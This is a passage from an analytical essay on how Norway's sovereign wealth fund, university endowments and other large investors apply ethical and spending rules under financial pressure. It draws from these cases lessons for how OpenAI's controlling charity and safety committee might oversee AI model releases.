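In August 2025 the ministry was under pressure to apply the rules more strictly. Norges Bank's *Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) records that the ministry asked for a new review of the fund's Israeli investments because conditions in Gaza and the West Bank had worsened. That summer the fund sold its shares in five Israeli banks and in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department objected to the Caterpillar sale in September.

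Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the rules would next force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). He said the world's seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's shares and argued that without them it would no longer be a broad global index fund, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice ale fondului*, a Romanian-language account of a Reuters report.

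The 16% worried him because excluding those seven companies could greatly reduce the fund's return. If they beat the rest of the market by 10 percentage points in a year, a fund without them would earn 1.6 points less, more than 50 times the average yearly cost of the existing exclusions. It would gain as much if they fell behind by 10 points, but in recent years excluding them would have reduced returns. Norges Bank later estimated that excluding just Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have cost 533 billion kroner between 2012 and 2025, according to *Förslaget* in the Swedish-language Dagens PS. That is about 38 billion a year, eight times what the existing exclusions cost at the fund's present size. The estimate depends on hindsight, though, because nobody in 2012 knew that these four companies would do so well.

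Parliament voted 85 to 17 for the suspension on 4 November 2025, as Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported. The minority Labor government won with conservative votes, against the parties it usually relies on. Even some conservatives questioned the hurry, since a change like this normally takes months or years.

Three days later the ministry issued temporary rules. The Council could still investigate companies, but it had to send its findings privately to Norges Bank and could no longer recommend an exclusion. NBIM could talk to the companies, vote its shares or sell them as an ordinary investment decision. MyJoyOnline reported that by October 2026 NBIM had not sold its shares in any company in response to the Council's findings. NBIM had less reason to sell, because such a sale would count against its managers if the shares then rose.

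The government denied that it was trying to avoid offending the United States, where the fund keeps more than half of its assets. A member of the Socialist Left party told parliament that the move was plainly about fear of President Trump's reaction. The timing fits her explanation that keeping the rule risked diplomatic harm, but the size of the technology holdings also fits Stoltenberg's explanation that keeping it risked financial harm.

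Stoltenberg also argued, more convincingly than he did about cost, that companies now sell the same computing services to armies and bookshops, which makes it hard to decide when a supplier contributes to a violation. But this doesn't explain why parliament had to stop the whole procedure during the review. The bank's board was free to reject a recommendation about Microsoft's conduct. The suspension spared it the embarrassment of then having to defend keeping the shares against the Council's published reasons for selling them.

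The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* concluded that a company can become so large that it is safe from divestment whatever it does. It suggested that the government feared problems with social media and AI would lead to more recommendations against technology companies. If so, the fund stopped applying its divestment rule to the companies building much of the world's AI just as the rule was about to affect them.

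### What the review proposed

On 15 October 2026, the commission the government had appointed to review the rules proposed letting the fund invest again in companies such as Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, which help make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* reported that this could lead to investments of tens of billions of dollars.

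The commission also wanted to permanently take away the Council's right to recommend exclusions, though the Council would still analyze the risk of serious violations. The Council's head, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted this, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). He thought the old model had kept politics out of decisions about individual companies. The commission, however, worried that other countries would treat ethical decisions as political and retaliate against Norway, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*.

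None of this is final. The ministry expects to present its own proposals in spring 2027, and parliament will probably vote in the middle of that year.

The proposal on weapons would relax the most expensive of the old rules, so money may have been part of the reason for it. But Norway also depends on NATO's nuclear weapons for its defense, which makes it awkward to call them unethical. The proposal on the Council is harder to explain by past returns, because conduct exclusions had made the fund money. The commission was more likely worried that a future recommendation might lose the fund money or cause trouble with an ally.

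Other long-term investors have answered the same question about weapons differently. PFA, a Danish pension fund, dropped its ban on large European arms companies in 2022 and earned 371% on its defense investments over the next 34 months, compared with 38% for a world share index, IPE reported. The Church of England's pension fund and endowment both have long horizons and a moral purpose, but they applied the same new ethical guidance differently in 2025. The pension fund began excluding companies that earn more than 5% of their revenue from defense, down from 10%, while the endowment replaced its fixed limit with case-by-case judgment.

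### Universities under financial stress

Universities provide evidence on a simpler promise, the rule each sets for how much of its endowment to spend. In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock, Kang and Weisbenner (2014) studied American doctoral universities over about two decades, including the crash of 2008. They compared what each university paid out with what its own rule called for. They measured shocks by the size of the endowment's gain or loss relative to the university's budget, because a 20% loss does much more harm to a university that relies on its endowment than to one that relies on tuition fees.

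Most of these rules smooth spending, as Yale's does, so a university breaks its rule if it cuts spending faster than the rule requires. For example, after a crash, a university might pay out only $42 million instead of the $47 million required by its rule, to protect its remaining capital.

Universities tended to pay out less from their endowments than their rules called for after losses, but did not pay out more after gains. An endowment is supposed to do the reverse in bad times, and universities that had lost money cut staff. Brown and colleagues call this hoarding. It was strongest where the endowment was worth about as much as when the university's president took office, which suggests that presidents did not want the fund to shrink during their tenure.

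No shareholder was forcing these universities to protect their capital, but their leaders wanted to, even at the expense of the teaching and research the money was for. A charity's directors could come to feel the same way about a large block of AI shares. The comparison is imperfect, because a payout rule is not an ethical rule, and a university may have good reasons to save cash in a crash, especially if it can't easily sell some of its investments.

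Harvard's dispute over fossil fuels was about an ethical rule. In 2013 its president, Drew Faust, refused to sell its fossil-fuel investments and said the endowment was "a resource, not an instrument to impel social or political change". Students sued the next year, and the Massachusetts courts dismissed the case because the students lacked standing, the same obstacle that keeps the public from suing OpenAI's charity. In 2020 Harvard's main faculty voted 179 to 20 for divestment.

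Harvard gave in to pressure to divest from fossil fuels in September 2021. By then its managers held no direct investments in companies that explore for fossil fuels, and its indirect holdings through private funds made up less than 2% of the endowment. The divestment campaign may have caused some of the decline in these holdings, but oil companies had also been poor investments for much of the previous decade. Either way, the policy had become cheap by the time Harvard adopted it, unlike the one Norway suspended when it threatened to become expensive.

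### Public funds as owners of AI companies

Some public funds already own stakes in the leading AI developers. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, it named the state funds of Singapore (GIC) and Qatar, along with the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, among its investors. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. Another Abu Dhabi company bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic stock that year from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

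Investment terms give public funds and endowments little formal power over safety at AI companies. OpenAI's investors cannot appoint a director, and Anthropic's founders can use their majority to outvote ordinary shareholders on most questions. A fund can still bargain before it invests in a private round, for example by asking for outside safety tests. But it negotiates in private and competes with other investors who may make no such demands.

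A state fund also serves its own state, whose plans for AI may have little to do with humanity's interests. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf states. He disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian governments, but thought it was very hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success". He also recognized that the hope of further investment could give these governments some influence, so even patient investors without a vote can put pressure on a company.

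Norway's fund is exposed to AI mostly through large listed companies. Nine of its ten largest shareholdings at the end of 2024 were in technology companies (Fortune, 2025). If it owned 1.5% of Microsoft, about its average stake in a company, then Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI at the restructuring would have given it an indirect interest of 0.4% in OpenAI. Anthropic's listing could also make the fund a direct shareholder in Anthropic, because NBIM buys shares in most companies that enter its index, though it rejects a few because of their risks.

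### The argument for the universal owner

A universal owner is an investor that owns a small part of almost every company. *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), by James Hawley and Andrew Williams, developed the idea. If one of its companies pollutes a river, a universal owner gains from the polluter's profits but loses on the farms and fisheries downstream. It should therefore care about harm that the polluter's other shareholders can ignore. ACCR, an Australian group that campaigns on climate risk, argues similarly about Norway's fund, calling climate change a financial risk to the whole system.

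The same reasoning applies to the AI company that would lose $5 billion by delaying a model and prevent $20 billion of expected harm. Let m be the fraction of the harm that would fall on companies in the fund's portfolio, including the developer. A fund that owns 1.5% of every company bears 1.5% of the cost and avoids 1.5% of the portfolio's losses. The 1.5% cancels out, so the fund gains from the delay if

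m × $20 billion > $5 billion

which means that m must be above 25%. The developer alone would have borne 5%.

A universal owner also owns shares in the developer's rivals. If half of the lost $5 billion went to those rivals, the delay would cost the portfolio $2.5 billion, and m would need to be only 12.5%. The next table assumes that m is 40%.

| | Owners of the developer alone | Owner of every company |
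|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Average harm avoided | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| Net result | $4 billion loss | $5.5 billion gain |

This result would give some very large investors a selfish reason to want caution, but a single fund would have trouble acting on it. A fund with 1.5% of every company would receive $82.5 million of the $5.5 billion gain. It would have few votes and would pay the whole cost of a campaign for the delay, while every other investor shared the benefit.

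Index investors own so many companies that they can give each one little attention. NBIM voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025 and held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies. Judging whether a developer has tested a model properly takes weeks of specialist work, and NBIM can't do that for every company it owns.

The way funds judge their managers also weakens the managers' incentive to prevent harm to the whole market. The ministry compares NBIM's return with the index, which NBIM trailed by 0.28 percentage points in 2025. If an AI disaster wiped 5% off every share in the world, the fund would lose an enormous sum, but the index would also fall by 5%, so NBIM would look no worse than before. The universal owner's argument is about this kind of market-wide loss. The ministry has a stronger reason to care about it than NBIM's managers do, because the ministry answers for the fund's total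 value.

A fund that holds the whole market also has a financial stake in AI. Ten companies, mostly large American technology firms, make up more than 20% of the value of the Norwegian fund's shares. Several of them profit when AI developers buy more chips and computing, so a delay would also reduce earnings elsewhere in the portfolio. When the ministry asked about this concentration, Norges Bank (2026) recommended broad diversification. But an index fund holds companies in proportion to their value, so AI companies will make up more of it as they grow.

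Finally, many harms do not affect share prices. An AI system that helped someone start an epidemic in a poor country might kill thousands of people who owned no shares and worked for no listed company. For such harm, m could be close to zero. Norway's citizens might care about those deaths, and their government could respond through aid or diplomacy. But according to the white paper, the fund is not a tool for any goal besides long-term saving, so its managers would have to leave the matter to others.

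### Selling shares or voting them

An owner who dislikes what a company does can sell its shares or keep them and try to change the company. Selling affects the company mainly through the share price. If enough investors sell, the price falls and raising money becomes more expensive for the company. But other investors buy the shares as soon as they look cheap. Berk and van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise companies' cost of capital by one percentage point.

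When Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded companies, their share prices reacted to the announcements, but the effect disappeared within months. There are some signs of a longer effect. While they were excluded, companies that the fund later readmitted earned about 5.6% a year more than their risk would explain, and the extra return vanished once they were back. Investors may have demanded a discount to hold the excluded shares. Or the companies may have been fixing their problems during those years, and investors noticed before the fund did.

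Exclusion may occasionally have changed what a company did. Norway's fund excluded 189 companies between 2004 and 2021 and readmitted 14% of them, including 11 that had changed what they produced. Those 11 may have had other reasons for the change.

Because AI developers depend heavily on new money, refusing to buy their new shares could matter more than selling existing shares in an oil company. If a group of large funds stayed out of a $100 billion share sale and the developer had to cut the price by 1% to attract other buyers, it would raise $1 billion less. That is much less than the $5 billion cost of the delay, so even a well-organized boycott might not persuade the developer to wait.

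*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) shows that, in theory, if most shareholders care even slightly about the public, voting can lead a company to the socially better choice when selling shares would not. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could delay releasing a model, which would cost it $5 billion and benefit society by $15 billion. A shareholder with $1,000 of shares would lose about $3.30 from the delay, so she would vote for it if she thought the benefit to society was worth $3.30 to her. If she instead sold her shares to a less scrupulous buyer, her conscience would be clear, but the model would still come out on the same day.

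Funds usually cast these votes on behalf of the people whose money they manage, and they have other things to consider. NBIM voted with companies' boards on 94% of resolutions in 2025. It supported 73 shareholder proposals on sustainability, down from 160 the year before, according to IPE. Fewer such proposals reached a vote, and NBIM thought their quality had declined. But NBIM also supported a smaller share of them, less than a quarter compared with about a third the year before. Also in 2025, Norway asked NBIM to rely on votes and dialogue instead of excluding companies.

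Dialogue with companies seems to have some effect. Of 59 companies that NBIM had pressed to set targets for cutting their emissions to zero, 17% adopted targets based on climate science, a higher rate than among similar companies it had not approached. These figures come from NBIM's evaluation of its own work, and it may have approached companies that were already more willing to change. They also count companies that adopted targets, which is easier than meeting them.

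The best-known success of shareholder voting came in 2021, when Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board. It succeeded because much larger index funds voted with it, and it argued mainly that ExxonMobil's strategy was bad for investors. A similar campaign could not win a majority of the board at OpenAI or Anthropic, however many funds joined it, because the rules that protect directors from impatient investors also limit the power of long-term investors who want more caution.

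### What an AI charity could borrow

OpenAI's charity could copy the Council on Ethics more easily than the fund. The Council had its own staff and budget, its members did not run the companies they judged, and it gave written reasons that outsiders could check. The Safety and Security Committee has more power than the Council did, because it can halt a release, while the Council could only advise. Like the Council, the Committee could publish its reasons, waiting until a model had been released or abandoned and removing dangerous technical details.

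OpenAI and Anthropic could also follow the way Norway's index treats excluded companies, and leave the cost of a delay out of the results they use to judge managers and set bonuses. An executive would then not miss a revenue target because a safety body held back a model for two months. This would reduce the pressure but not remove it, because staff would still see the value of their shares fall.

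A spending limit would also help, provided the charity kept its commitments small. Norway followed its spending guideline, but its fund grew so large that the country came to depend on it for a quarter of public spending. The OpenAI Foundation spends less than 1% of its assets a year and has few grantees that could not survive a bad year. It could avoid becoming dependent on high returns by making new long-term commitments only when it had cash or other investments to pay for them.

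The Council's pace would not suit an AI laboratory. The Council could spend years on a company because the fund's small holding did little harm in the meantime. The Safety and Security Committee had less than four weeks to review Astra. A committee with so little time needs to do most of its investigating before the model is finished.

A controlling charity cannot copy Norway's practice of selling its shares in companies it objects to. When the fund sold Caterpillar, it ended its own involvement and still had thousands of other companies. If the OpenAI Foundation thought a model was too dangerous, selling its ordinary shares would not stop the release, and giving up the Class N stock would hand the decision to someone else. The foundation has to approve or block the model itself, and it remains responsible for the result.

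The Foundation would also have far more of its wealth at stake than Norway did, because it keeps nearly all of it in one company. The seven companies that worried Stoltenberg made up 16% of the fund's shares, and parliament suspended the rules before the Council had recommended excluding any of them. The Foundation's directors could decide to look less closely at their company without voting in public.
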